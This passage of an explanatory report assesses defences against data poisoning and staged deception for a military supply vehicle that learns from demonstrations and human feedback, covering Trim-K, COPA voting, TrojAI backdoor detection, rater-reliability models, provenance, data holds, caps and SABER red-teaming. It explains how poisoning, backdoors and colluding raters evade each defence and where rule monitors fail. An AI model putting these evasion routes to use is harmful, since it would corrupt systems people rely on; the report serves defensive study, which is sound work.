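| Jamming that loses honest records | Easier | Little effect | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| Pooled allied data | Easier with a cue, harder without | Easier with a cue, harder without | Harder if allies see more | Harder if allies see more |
| No view of the effect | Harder | Harder | Harder | Harder |
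| Low chance of selection | Harder | Harder | Harder | Harder, except for lasting decoys |
| Physical cost and disruption | Little effect | Little effect | Harder | Harder |
| Human review of records | Harder | Somewhat harder | Little effect | Little effect |

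## Which defences from machine learning carry over?

Machine-learning researchers have developed defences that limit the damage from false records, often without identifying which records are false. Each defence depends on assumptions about the attack, and all of these assumptions can fail in war.

| Assumption | Defence that depends on it | How war can break it |
|---|---|---|
| False records look unusual | Giving inconsistent demonstrations less weight | An accurate recording of a staged event looks normal |
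| False records are a minority | Imitation based on medians | There may be few honest records of the situation that matters |
| The defender knows a limit on their number | Trimming preference labels, voting among policies | One staged event can affect every driver who passes |
| Some data or models are certainly clean | Backdoor detection | The opponent may have been active since recording began |
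| Sources make independent mistakes | Estimating raters' reliability | One decoy can fool everybody |
| The world holds still | Certificates for machines that keep learning | Both sides keep changing their tactics |

None of these defences carries over completely to war. Several would make it harder to corrupt a large archive by altering files, but they do little about staged events, because the data contain no error for a filter to detect.

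### False records look unusual

Suppose the supply vehicle learns from ten recordings of drivers approaching the same junction. In eight the driver brakes, and in two, which an attacker has altered, the driver appears to accelerate. A policy that matches all ten has to be unpredictable at the junction. Entropy measures how unpredictable it is:

H = −Σ P(action) ln P(action)

With an 80–20 split, the entropy is 0.50. If training excludes the two altered recordings, every remaining driver brakes and the entropy falls to zero.

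*Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence that gives each demonstration a weight and adjusts the weights during training, so that demonstrations that add a lot of entropy count for less. The user has to state in advance the minimum number of trustworthy demonstrations.

In a grid of 25 squares, the method gave false demonstrations no weight and split the weight equally between the two correct ones. Accuracy was 83 per cent with false demonstrations present and 100 per cent without them. In two standard simulated control tasks, one of them driving an underpowered car up a hill, performance held up while the false demonstrations were a minority. Once they outnumbered the correct ones, the policy became nearly random.

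This follows from the formula, because a split of two honest drivers to eight false ones has the same entropy as eight to two, and the easiest way to reduce that entropy is to ignore the honest pair. Random demonstrations were easier to detect, even when they outnumbered the correct ones, because they also contradicted one another, which an attacker's demonstrations normally would not.

A backdoor also escapes this filter if the features that describe the scene include the attacker's cue. The cue makes the honest and the altered records equally predictable, so neither group adds any entropy. The filter could do harm when events are staged. If 29 drivers turn off at false mine-warning signs and one drives straight on, that one looks like the faulty record.

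The method does not guarantee any limit on the remaining damage, and it handles only a fixed list of actions, so developers would have to divide a steering angle into steps. It could remove a careless driver's recordings, but it fails as a defence against an opponent.

### False records are a minority

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, dropped the requirement that false records look unusual. Their method replaces the average loss in behaviour cloning with a median of means. The basic form of this technique divides the records into groups, averages the loss within each group and takes the median of those averages. A few wildly wrong records can distort an ordinary average by any amount, but to do the same to the median they must corrupt half the groups.

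If 50 of 1,000 records are false, the software needs at least 101 groups. At most 50 groups can then contain a false record, so at least 51 contain none, and the median stays within the range of those groups' averages. With only ten groups of 100, one false record in each would corrupt all ten. But with 101 groups, each contains only about ten records, so its average is noisy.

With this simple change, the error is guaranteed to shrink with more data at nearly the same rate as in ordinary behaviour cloning on clean demonstrations, even if a constant fraction of the data consists of arbitrary outliers. The method was competitive with existing ones in experiments on simulated continuous-control tasks, which are closer to steering than grid tasks are.

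But the guarantee covers the dataset as a whole, and an attacker may care about only one situation. Suppose that only 60 of the 1,000 records show a checkpoint, and that 50 of those are the false ones. The false records make up 5 per cent of the data but 83 per cent of the checkpoint records. Even if the median excludes them all, only ten honest checkpoint records remain, scattered among about a hundred groups. Most groups contain no checkpoint, so a policy could handle checkpoints badly with little effect on the median loss.

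This defence carries over in part. It should help against altered files in a large archive that covers the important situations well, but much less in the small batches of recent data that an army may prefer during a fast-moving campaign.

### The defender knows how many records are false

An exact limit on the attack allows more precise guarantees. One example for preference labels is Trim-K, a method from *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It uses the earlier result that, in a log-linear policy trained with DPO, a flipped label shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector. Trim-K scores every comparison by the length of that shift:

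score = β ‖ψ(s, preferred action) − ψ(s, rejected action)‖

A flip swaps the two actions but leaves the length of the difference unchanged, so an attacker cannot lower a comparison's score by flipping it. The developer chooses K, an upper limit on the number of flips. The software removes the K comparisons with the highest scores, even if nothing seems wrong with them, and runs DPO on the rest.

Removing honest comparisons causes an error of its own. The paper proves that trimming changes the average gradient on clean data by at most

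4βK/N

where N is the number of comparisons. With β = 0.1, K = 100 and N = 10,000, this is 0.004. Flips among the remaining comparisons can add at most 2βK/(N − K), or about 0.002, which makes 0.006 in total. The average gradient can never be longer than 0.2 with these settings, so the bound is fairly tight.

However, the same arithmetic applies to DPO without any defence, where a hundred flips can shift the average gradient by at most 2βK/N, or 0.002. The formula therefore limits the harm that trimming can do, but does not show that trimming helps. Trimming helps only if the comparisons it removes resemble the rest closely enough that the actual error is well below the bound. The proof also divides the gradient error by a measure of curvature to limit the policy's behaviour, and this limit is loose when the curvature is very small.

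The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons of written answers and a policy with 384 weights. In the attacks, 30 per cent of the labels were false, and the defender knew exactly how many. The table shows how far each policy was from one trained on clean labels, measured as a KL divergence, where zero means the two are identical. Regularisation is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

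| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips of the highest-scoring pairs | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with regularisation | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with regularisation | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| DPO corrected for random noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

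Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons it removes. Against the targeted attack, the more realistic threat, it did slightly worse than no defence because it removed only 42 per cent of the flipped comparisons. Regularisation accounted for most of the improvement against this attack, and trimming added a little more.

The researchers describe 30 per cent as a severe stress test. They also tried smaller attacks on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. When the targeted attack flipped 5 per cent of the labels, Trim-K with regularisation ended at least twice as far from the clean policy as undefended DPO did. At 10 per cent, the two were about equal on one dataset and DPO was closer on the others. The defence was better on all three only at 20 per cent and above. Many of the successful attacks on reward models described earlier needed between 1 and 10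 per cent, so against attacks of that size, using this defence could be worse than using none.

The defender also has to choose K. The guarantee doesn't apply if K is smaller than the true number of flips, and training loses honest data if K is too large. When the researchers set K to 30 per cent on data with no flips, the policy moved 0.018 away from the clean one. In another test, they chose K by comparing each result with a policy trained on clean labels, a comparison an army could not make, and 21 of the 36 choices were below the true number of flips.

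Trim-K could well remove rare and important comparisons. The score is high when two behaviours have very different features. If the features of stopping for a crowd and driving through it differ by 1.8, the score is 0.18 at β = 0.1. Two slightly different positions in the lane might differ by 0.2, which gives a score of 0.02. Suppose that 40 of the supply vehicle's 10,000 comparisons concern crowds and all of them offer such a stark choice. Trimming the top 100 could then remove all the feedback about crowds. The experiments report only averages over all situations, which would hardly change.

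Trim-K fails as an automatic defence for the supply vehicle. Its score could still be useful if the army sent the highest-scoring comparisons to trusted people to judge again instead of deleting them, which would keep the crowds in the data. But the score is exact only for log-linear policies, and the researchers have done only preliminary tests with very small neural networks.

#### Voting among separately trained policies

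A certified defence comes with a proof that holds for every attack within a stated limit. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presented the first for offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded situations, actions and rewards without letting it practise. COPA divides the recordings into groups, trains a separate policy on each group and has the policies vote on every action. Each recording's group depends only on the recording itself, so an attacker who adds one false recording affects only one group and therefore one vote.

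Suppose the army trains 50 policies, and at a certain crossing 38 of them vote to brake and 12 to drive on. If the attacker changes k votes, braking still wins as long as

38 − k > 12 + k

The outcome stays the same if up to 12 votes change, so adding 12 false drives cannot alter it, whatever they contain. Altering an existing drive can affect two groups, because the altered version may land in a different group from the original. The same margin therefore protects against only six altered drives.

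The guarantee is weakest when the vote is close, and COPA points out that votes tend to be closer in what it calls bottleneck states, where a bad choice is especially harmful. At a difficult crossing, for example, the policies might split 27 to 23 in favour of braking, and that decision would survive one changed vote but not two. Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies is only certain to survive 24 changes, and the false mine-warning signs in the earlier example affected 30 drivers.

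The experiments used 50 policies on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and a simple highway-driving simulator. The guarantees were strongest in Freeway, where the right action usually stays the same for several moments. Adding up votes over the last few moments made them even stronger. In Breakout and on the highway, where the right action changes more quickly, counting only the current vote was often better. A supply vehicle might therefore benefit more from adding up recent votes on an open road than in a crowded village.

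COPA can also guarantee a minimum total reward, but the proof assumes that each journey starts in the same place and that the same actions always have the same results. The second assumption does not hold on a road, where people behave less predictably.

The drawback is that each of 50 policies learns from only about 2 per cent of the recordings, which may be acceptable for an archive of a million. The US Army robot described earlier learned from a dozen drives at most, too few to divide among 50 policies. The vote also guarantees only the action that the same policies would have chosen after training on unpoisoned recordings, and policies trained on so little data may choose badly.

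Wu and colleagues warn users not to rely on the guarantee if an attacker can change many recordings or the training software. Later work on certificates for offline reinforcement learning includes *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Voting carries over in part, since it can protect a large archive against an intruder or contributor who can corrupt only a few drives.

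### Some data or models are certainly clean

Developers can inspect the finished policy for a backdoor instead of cleaning the data. The largest test of this approach was TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports its results. From 2020, government and university teams built collections of clean and backdoored models, and competing teams tried to tell them apart. The collections included image classifiers, language-processing models, cyberattack detectors and models trained by reinforcement learning.

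Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical peculiarities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models if the inspector has a reference set of similar models. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to reconstruct a cue that would cause it to misbehave. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful method, especially as the models grew.

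Many detectors learned from models that the organisers had labelled as clean or backdoored. An army with one supply-vehicle policy has no such collection, and if it trained more policies on the same suspect archive, they might all contain the same backdoor. Most teams adapted their methods to work with little or no reference data. One of the more successful techniques was to train several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and then look for discrepancies between them.

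Detectors also tended to overfit to the models they were developed on. Many still worked when the model's design changed, but they were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the length of training. Methods that worked on images often needed considerable changes to work on language, and they would probably need more to work on a policy that combines cameras, written orders and movement.

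A backdoor that works only some of the time can be harder to detect. The usual score for a detector is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. Results were much worse in a small test on 12 language models. Four detectors had scored a perfect 1 on models whose backdoors worked more than 95 per cent of the time, but when the backdoors were less reliable, the scores varied widely and in the worst case were close to 0.5.

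This matters for robots, because their backdoors are often unreliable. In one physical test described earlier, a robot arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials. An unreliable backdoor can still be enough for an opponent who wants one convoy in three to take the wrong turn. In tests by Syeda and Elmahallawy, detectors often disagreed about the same backdoored robot policy, so passing one check is weak evidence that a policy is safe.

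False alarms are a further problem. Clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and these can look like planted backdoors. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored policies, wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones, and one policy in 100 has a backdoor. Then

P(backdoor | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8 per cent

Eleven out of twelve alarms would be false. Some of these would still be useful because they would reveal accidental shortcuts, which can also cause crashes and which an enemy could learn to exploit. But an army that withdrew its vehicles after every alarm would often do so for no reason.

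Defenders who find a backdoor still cannot reliably remove it. Further training, deleting parts of the network and copying its behaviour into a new model all reduced the threat, some with little loss of ordinary performance. Reese and colleagues nevertheless conclude that complete removal is unsolved, because defenders cannot be sure that nothing remains. They also consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models, although the programme did not test models with more than about seven billion parameters.

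This defence, too, carries over in part. Inspection does not reduce the policy's performance and may catch a strong backdoor, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the policy has no backdoor. Inspection is also not designed to detect ordinary false lessons. A vehicle that has learned to take the river road every morning, for example, has no hidden response for a detector to find.

### Sources make independent mistakes

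If several people judge the same clips, software can estimate how reliable each person is. The standard approach is the Dawid-Skene model, which dates from 1979. In a simple version for two choices, rater j gives the right answer with probability p_j, and each rater's mistakes are independent of everybody else's. The best way to combine the answers is then a weighted vote, in which each rater's weight is

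ln[p_j / (1 − p_j)]

A rater who is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of about 2.2, one who is right 60 per cent of the time has 0.4, and one who guesses has zero. Nobody knows these probabilities at the start, so the software takes the majority answers as provisionally correct, measures how often each rater agrees with them, recalculates the answers with the new weights and repeats the process until the results settle. If mistakes are independent and most raters do better than chance, the estimates become accurate as labels accumulate. The drawback is that several people have to judge each clip, so a team that collects five judgements per clip covers a fifth as many clips as it would with one.

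The method should work well against carelessness, and against a lone rater who lies about everything. A rater who lies selectively is harder to catch. Suppose 5 per cent of the clips show checkpoints, and a rater who is normally right 90 per cent of the time reverses every answer about them. The rater's overall accuracy becomes

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86 per cent

This looks like an ordinary rater making slightly more mistakes than usual. The rater's weight falls only from 2.2 to 1.8, and the same weight applies to the clips about which the rater always lies. Developers could estimate reliability separately for each kind of clip, but they would then have fewer labels for each estimate and would have to guess which kinds the rater lied about.

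If raters collude, the method can do more damage than a simple majority vote. Suppose five people judge most of the clips, and three of them have agreed to give the same false answers. The software treats those answers as correct and scores the three colluders as nearly perfect. The two honest raters agree with them only 10 per cent of the time, so the honest raters' weights are −2.2. If another clip goes to both honest raters and one colluder, a simple majority would get it right, but the weighted vote counts the honest answers as evidence for the opposite and gets it wrong.

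The closest experimental evidence comes from the last row of the table on Trim-K. That method corrects DPO for random mistakes instead of rating individual people, but it also assumes that errors are independent. If a share e of the labels is wrong, it replaces the ordinary loss with

[(1 − e) × loss for the recorded label − e × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

At e = 0.3, the correction makes every label pull the policy more strongly towards the recorded choice. The pull is proportional to 1 − p for an ordinary label and to 1.75 − p for a corrected one, where p is the probability that the policy implies for that label. If 30 per cent of the labels in every situation are wrong, the extra pulls in opposite directions cancel, leaving exactly the pull that clean labels would have had. This is why the method did best against random flips, with a divergence of 0.010.

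If all the labels in one situation are false, however, nothing there cancels the extra pull, which stays at 0.75 or more even when the policy already favours the wrong answer with certainty. Against the targeted attack, the corrected method ended almost four times as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO did, even though it was given the exact share of false labels.

In war, honest raters can also share a mistake. If nine out of ten operators take a wooden launcher for a real one, a reliability model will rate those nine as reliable and the tenth as careless. Adding raters would not help unless some of them had seen different evidence. Many preferences also have no single right answer. A driver who has survived an ambush may judge a parked car differently from everybody else, and the model would treat that judgement as an error.

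Estimating reliability therefore carries over in part. It can find careless raters and some dishonest ones, but it fails if raters collude or if the same staged evidence has misled them all. An army could mix in test clips whose correct answers it had established by other means, and score raters against those answers instead of the majority's. A rater who lied only about checkpoints would still pass every test that did not involve one.

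### The world holds still

All the defences discussed so far are designed for attacks on a fixed set of records before training. If a vehicle keeps learning, an opponent can watch how it changes and adapt the attack. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) developed certificates for this case in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*.

As a simple example, suppose the supply vehicle keeps a running estimate of how much room drivers leave when they pass people on foot. Each new observation z moves the estimate θ slightly:

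new θ = (1 − η)θ + ηz

where η is the learning rate. If honest drivers leave 3 metres on average, and 5 per cent of observations are false ones that show 1 metre, the estimate settles around

0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.9 metres

The shift is small because the attacker supplies few observations and can only claim values within a plausible range. The certificates depend on the same two limits, but they also cover an attacker who sees the model's state at every step and uses it to choose each false observation.

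The proof works like bookkeeping. The defender picks any function λ that assigns a number to each state of the model. For every strategy the attacker could use, the long-run average damage is then at most

the maximum, over θ and the false observation, of damage(θ) + E[λ(new θ)] − λ(θ)

where E is the expected value after the next observation. This works because the value of λ at the end of one step is its value at the start of the next. Over a long run, the gains and losses in λ cancel and only the damage remains. The defender then searches for the λ that gives the lowest limit.

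Bose and colleagues also used the certificates to choose how strongly to regularise a model, giving up some accuracy on clean data for a lower limit on the damage from poisoning. They tested linear classifiers that distinguish two kinds of image, with between 1 and 5 per cent of the observations poisoned. None of the three attacks they tried did more damage than the certified limit. The experiment closest to human feedback used a simple reward model, a weighted sum of features from an existing language model, to predict how helpful or correct people would find a chatbot's answers. This model was much more exposed to poisoning when its settings were poorly chosen.

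These are small models, and extending the method to neural networks is future work. The assumptions are a more basic obstacle in war. The calculation requires the rate of poisoning and the distribution of honest data to be known and constant. Suppose drivers start passing people at 1.5 metres because snipers now cover the middle of the road. The vehicle should do the same, but the certificate still measures damage as distance from 3 metres. Strong regularisation would also slow the vehicle's adjustment to the real change. Before calculating a new certificate, the army would have to establish which new observations were honest.

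The guarantee also concerns a long-run average, whereas the fighting around a village may last only a few days. In one respect it is stricter than an army needs, since an opponent across the front line can rarely see the state of the model. The method does not yet work for a vehicle that learns how an enemy behaves or how people react to the vehicle. It might suit something more stable, such as the vehicle's stopping distance on wet gravel.

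## What can be done when the records are genuine but the events were staged?

Suppose the army's vehicles sign every recording as they make it. When drivers turn off at the opponent's false mine-warning signs, the signature proves that the images, positions and steering commands are exactly what their vehicle recorded. It doesn't show who put up the signs or whether there were any mines behind them. To protect the supply vehicle from this kind of deception, the army has to find out more about the events themselves or limit how much the supply vehicle can learn from any one of them.

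### What signatures can and cannot prove

Provenance is a verifiable history of where a record came from and who has changed it. Software computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one pixel or label does. The person or device responsible then signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The most relevant official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with two other American agencies and cyber-security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends signatures for the data used in RLHF as well as in ordinary training. Anyone who revises a record should sign the new version, and a signed, append-only ledger should keep the history. The guidance lists insiders and network intruders as threats from the moment data arrives, and it recommends fresh checks each time user feedback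 enters a model.

These measures should work well against altered files. An intruder who flipped 30 of the checkpoint labels would leave 30 labels that no longer matched their signatures. An employee with a valid key could sign the false versions, but the ledger would show who had made the changes. The burden is mostly administrative, because every camera, contractor and rater needs a key. There is also a security risk, because an enemy who captures a vehicle may capture its key too.

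A signature can show whether a record has been changed since it was signed. It cannot show that a rater lied, that false satellite-navigation signals misled the receiver, or that a launcher was made of wood. According to the NSA guidance, content credentials, which are signed notes about the origin and editing of a photograph or video, do not alone show whether the content is "true".

Provenance is still useful after engineers discover a deception. If every record includes a trustworthy time, place and unit, they can find all the drives past the false signs.

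### Confirming what happened

The army could require a different kind of sensor or source to confirm an outcome before a label counts. Suppose operators have reported 100 launchers in the open, of which 50 are real and 50 are dummies that look perfect on camera. A heat sensor detects a warm engine in 90 per cent of the real ones and mistakes 20 per cent of the dummies for real. If only confirmed reports count, 45 real launchers and 10 dummies remain:

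45 / (45 + 10) ≈ 82 per cent

With the values used earlier, reporting a launcher is then worth 4 × 0.82 − 1, or about 2.3, compared with 1 for searching the trees. A second camera would have added almost nothing, because a dummy that looks real on one camera will usually look real on another.

The improvement disappears if the opponent puts a heater in every dummy. Defense One reports that Chinese companies already sell camouflage that hides radar, infrared and visual signatures at once, as well as full-scale inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. The article in PLA Daily also mentions imitating engine vibration. The American brigade in Germany fooled two sources at the same time by placing radio emitters beside its inflatable guns. A useful second source, such as an inspection of the wreck, is therefore one that the opponent cannot deceive with the same props.

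Requiring confirmation also shrinks the dataset. In Kosovo, NATO could not confirm 60 of the 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, so a strict rule would have discarded a third of the reports, including some real hits. The remaining reports are also unrepresentative. A drone trained only on launchers with warm engines may learn to ignore those parked overnight. Developers could give unconfirmed reports less weight instead of deleting them, but this would let some of the deception through.

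Demonstrations need slightly different treatment, because a driver who turns off at a mine-warning sign has acted sensibly. If engineers search the ridge road and find no mines, the army can keep the drive as an example of how to respond to such signs. It should leave the drive out of any data used to teach the vehicle which roads are dangerous.

### A two-week hold

Engineers may need days to search a road, so the army could hold back all recordings from training until the search is finished. Suppose the false signs go up on 1 May and engineers establish on 15 May that there are no mines. A supply vehicle that retrains every night starts avoiding the ridge road almost at once and continues for two weeks. If the army holds every recording for two weeks, it can remove the affected drives before training, and the vehicle never learns to avoid the road.

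Suppose the enemy really does mine the ridge road on 1 May. The drivers change their route that day, but their detours do not enter the vehicle's training data until 15 May. If the vehicle makes ten trips a day and nobody intervenes, it will drive towards the mines 140 times.

| Length of hold | Days on a false lesson exposed after 14 days | Days on a false lesson exposed after 90 days | Days behind a real change |
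|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 90 | 0 |
| 7 days | 7 | 83 | 7 |
| 14 days | 0 | 76 | 14 |
| 28 days | 0 | 62 | 28 |

Let s be the number of staged campaigns in a year and r the number of real changes. Let h_s be the harm done by each day on a false lesson, and h_r the harm done by each day on an outdated one. If the army exposes each deception after D days and holds data for H days, then

net benefit of the hold = s · h_s · min(D, H) − r · h_r · H

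Up to H = D, both terms grow in proportion to H, so a hold is worthwhile only if s · h_s is greater than r · h_r. In that case the best hold lasts D days, since a longer one adds delay without adding protection. Otherwise the army should not hold data at all. If real changes are four times as common as staged campaigns, a hold is worthwhile only when a day of acting on a false lesson does more than four times as much harm as a day of acting on an outdated one. That is possible because the opponent chooses what the false lesson will lead the army to do and can prepare to exploit it.

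In practice, the time to exposure will vary, so the best hold lasts until the share of deceptions still undiscovered falls to (r · h_r) / (s · h_s). If that ratio is a quarter, the army should wait until three-quarters of deceptions would normally have been discovered. The calculation assumes that real changes outlast the hold. If the enemy cleared its mines after ten days, the vehicle would start avoiding the road four days after it had become safe.

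The army can reduce the delay by handling urgent facts outside training. A commander could mark the ridge road as mined on the vehicle's map the same day, as with the US Army robot's danger zones, and correct the map if the report proved false. This works for roads and zones, but a map cannot easily show a change in how close the vehicle should pass to parked cars.

The army might also use some records sooner than others, e.g. by training immediately on those that make the vehicle more cautious and holding back those that make it bolder. But an opponent who wants supplies to arrive late could exploit this by staging events that make the vehicle more cautious.

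Holding records back from training helps only if somebody investigates in the meantime. If nobody examines a wooden decoy launcher during a two-week hold, the records of it enter training on day 15 looking as reliable as any others.

### Caps on one unit, place or week

Some deceptions will outlast any hold, so an army may also want to limit how much a single source can teach. Suppose 1,000 recordings show how drivers react to warning signs. The ridge road supplied 300 of them, and the rest came from dozens of other places. If no place may contribute more than 5 per cent of the total weight, each recording from the ridge counts for

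(0.05 × 700) / (0.95 × 300) ≈ 0.12

or about an eighth of a normal recording. The false signs then have much less effect on how the vehicle treats signs elsewhere.

COPA, the voting defence described earlier, could apply a similar cap. Thirty misled drivers could change up to 30 of its 50 votes. If developers instead assigned all the recordings from one place to one policy, a staged event there would change only one vote, however many drivers passed. The drawback is that the other 49 policies would have no training data from that place.

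A cap by place cannot correct a false lesson about that place, because all the evidence about the ridge road comes from the ridge road. A cap by week can help. If each of the last ten weeks counts equally, the opponent has to keep its signs up for six weeks before the detours form a majority. But the drivers' response to real mines would also take six weeks to form a majority, three times the delay from the two-week hold.

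Caps by unit have a similar disadvantage. The first unit to meet a new weapon may be the only one with useful experience of it, and the cap would reduce that unit's influence just when the rest of the army needed to learn from it. None of the experiments described so far tested caps against staged events.

### Choosing raters by lot

Experimental evidence supports one measure, which limits anyone's power to decide who judges what. In the feedback-gerrymandering study, a neutral rule that fixed half of the pairings between raters and road videos greatly reduced the manipulator's influence. Liu and colleagues call this public reservation.

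The gap between the models that the manipulator pushed up and those it pushed down fell by about 61 per cent. The result was almost the same with a second image model, where the gap fell from 9.0 points to 3.5. The researchers still collected all 864 judgements, so this protection used no extra feedback. But whoever draws up the schedule can no longer freely match clips to the raters with the most expertise or time.

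Another rule, which grouped items by similar content and fixed how many each person judged from each group, worked less reliably. For road videos, the gap was 5.0 points, compared with 6.5 when the researchers grouped items without regard to similarity. For chatbot answers, the rule did not clearly reduce the gap.

Liu and colleagues also tried correcting the finished model with 576 independent judgements of other videos. After they adjusted both the level and spread of its scores, the manipulator no longer had a measurable effect on how many videos the model rated as highly hazardous. An army could do the same only if it had judgements it trusted.

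In the supply vehicle example, a lottery could pick raters from several units after a clip arrives. An opponent who parked cars on the road used by ambush survivors could then no longer count on those survivors to rate the footage. But the lottery would not change who had been driving, and every rater would still see the same wooden launcher.

### Keeping a way back

An army can look for false lessons by testing each new model on scenes never used in training. The scenes should come from places the opponent could not reach, and the army should know what really happened in them. Suppose the old model behaves correctly in 190 of 200 crowd scenes and the new one in 170. The difference is 10 percentage points, more than three times its standard error if the results are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 20 scenes and scores of 19 and 17, the difference would be about equal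 to its standard error, which is weak evidence that the new model is worse.

A drop in the score shows that the model has changed, but not that somebody deceived it. If the enemy has started hiding fighters in crowds, a vehicle that has correctly learned to keep its distance from crowds may fail a test recorded before that change. The army therefore has to update the test set as well, taking the same care to establish which events are genuine. The set should also include deliberate deceptions, such as dummy launchers filmed on the army's own range. Even then, the test will not detect a false lesson about a place or cue that is missing from the set.

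If a model proves to be corrupted, the quickest repair is to reinstall an earlier one. Suppose the signs went up on 3 May and the army discovers the deception on 24 May. It can reinstall the 2 May model that night, but it loses three weeks of genuine learning. Engineers can then recover most of that learning by retraining without the affected drives. They also have to leave out the vehicle's own trips along the river road, because the false lesson influenced them.

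*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, supports keeping such a fallback. It describes methods for removing a false lesson from a finished model as immature and costly, and concludes that no single layer of defence can reliably prevent poisoning. It advises those responsible for a mission to assume that some poisoning will occur and to plan how they will operate when they cannot fully trust the system.

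An army can return to a clean model only if it saved one before the deception began. The NSA guidance accepts that organisations may need to delete old data that is no longer relevant, but an army that deletes too much would also lose the data it needs to retrain.

### Limits that feedback cannot change

Some behaviour may be too important to leave to learning. The army could write a separate program that checks every action the policy proposes:

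action taken = the policy's most probable action among those the rules allow

Feedback can change which of the allowed actions the vehicle prefers, but it cannot make a forbidden action allowed. If the rules require the vehicle to stop at every manned checkpoint, it will still stop after a thousand false approvals of creeping past. Changing a rule would take a signed order from a named officer.

These rules are only as good as the software that recognises the situation. A rule about people does nothing if the vehicle fails to detect them, and the ability to detect people usually comes from training data too. Like the safety monitors described earlier, rules miss harmful actions that are permitted, such as taking the river road. A list of approved roads would cover that case, but somebody has to keep it up to date.

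An opponent can also exploit a fixed rule. If the vehicle always stops for a person in the road, an ambusher can send someone into its path. A learned policy might be able to tell bait from a lost child, although the opponent could also have corrupted what it learned. Fixed limits are best suited to actions that would be wrong whatever the opponent was doing, such as driving into a crowd at speed. For other decisions, the vehicle could stop at a distance and ask a person what to do.

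### Testing for deception

The most relevant public test programme is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, researchers have usually tested attacks on AI in conditions much more controlled than a battlefield, so the risks to military systems "remain largely unknown". SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years.

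The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, gave self-driving supply trucks as an example in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. He argued that testers had focused too much on the model and too little on its surroundings, sensors and data. The plan he described has four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, nine months with drones and a final phase to write up the lessons.

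DARPA expected the programme to begin in November 2025. The defence company BAE Systems received its contract on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). It is worth $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. Whether the programme began in November or February, its ground-vehicle exercises should have been under way by autumn 2026.

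Neither DARPA's programme page nor the contractors' announcements report any results. The lack of published results is weak evidence about how the tests are going, because DARPA has to approve every publication, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

SABER's plans partly cover the learning process. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) lists eight points at which an enemy could attack a system. At the first, the enemy manipulates the environment to poison the training data, as a staged event does. When a prospective contractor asked whether the defending team would retrain on poisoned data, DARPA replied that it would test "poisoned data pipelines" but could not guarantee retraining. It also said that SABER was not interested in defence,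 so the programme is unlikely to compare defences such as holds, caps or rater lotteries.

The main score could also miss a successful deception. Bastian defines the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

where P is the system's performance under attack as a fraction of its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each on a standard scale, and the weights θ add up to one. For ground vehicles, performance means average speed.

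If the three weights are equal, an attack that halves the vehicle's speed, with T and C both at 0.2, scores 3.3. A month of false mine-warning signs might send the vehicle down the river road at full speed. That attack, with P = 1, T = 1 and C = 0.2, scores only 1.4, even if the road leads into an ambush. The drone exercises measure mission success, which would reflect an ambush but might not reveal a false lesson that had not yet done any damage.

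Earlier American programmes addressed other problems. TrojAI asked teams to find backdoors in finished models. GARD, a DARPA programme on guaranteeing AI robustness against deception, developed ways to evaluate attacks on vision and autonomy systems, according to *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026). The white paper also notes that testing a model only in normal conditions provides no evidence of how it will behave against an adversary.

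Exercises with real and false targets come closer to the conditions of war. In August 2023, a Chinese air force drone regiment added both to its drills, so its pilots had to tell decoys from real targets. Defense One reports that PLA writers also want deception built into simulations, so that commanders practise overruling bad advice from a machine. The article urges the United States to include real and fake targets in every major exercise. As described, these exercises test people and finished systems but do not show what a machine would learn from recordings of them.

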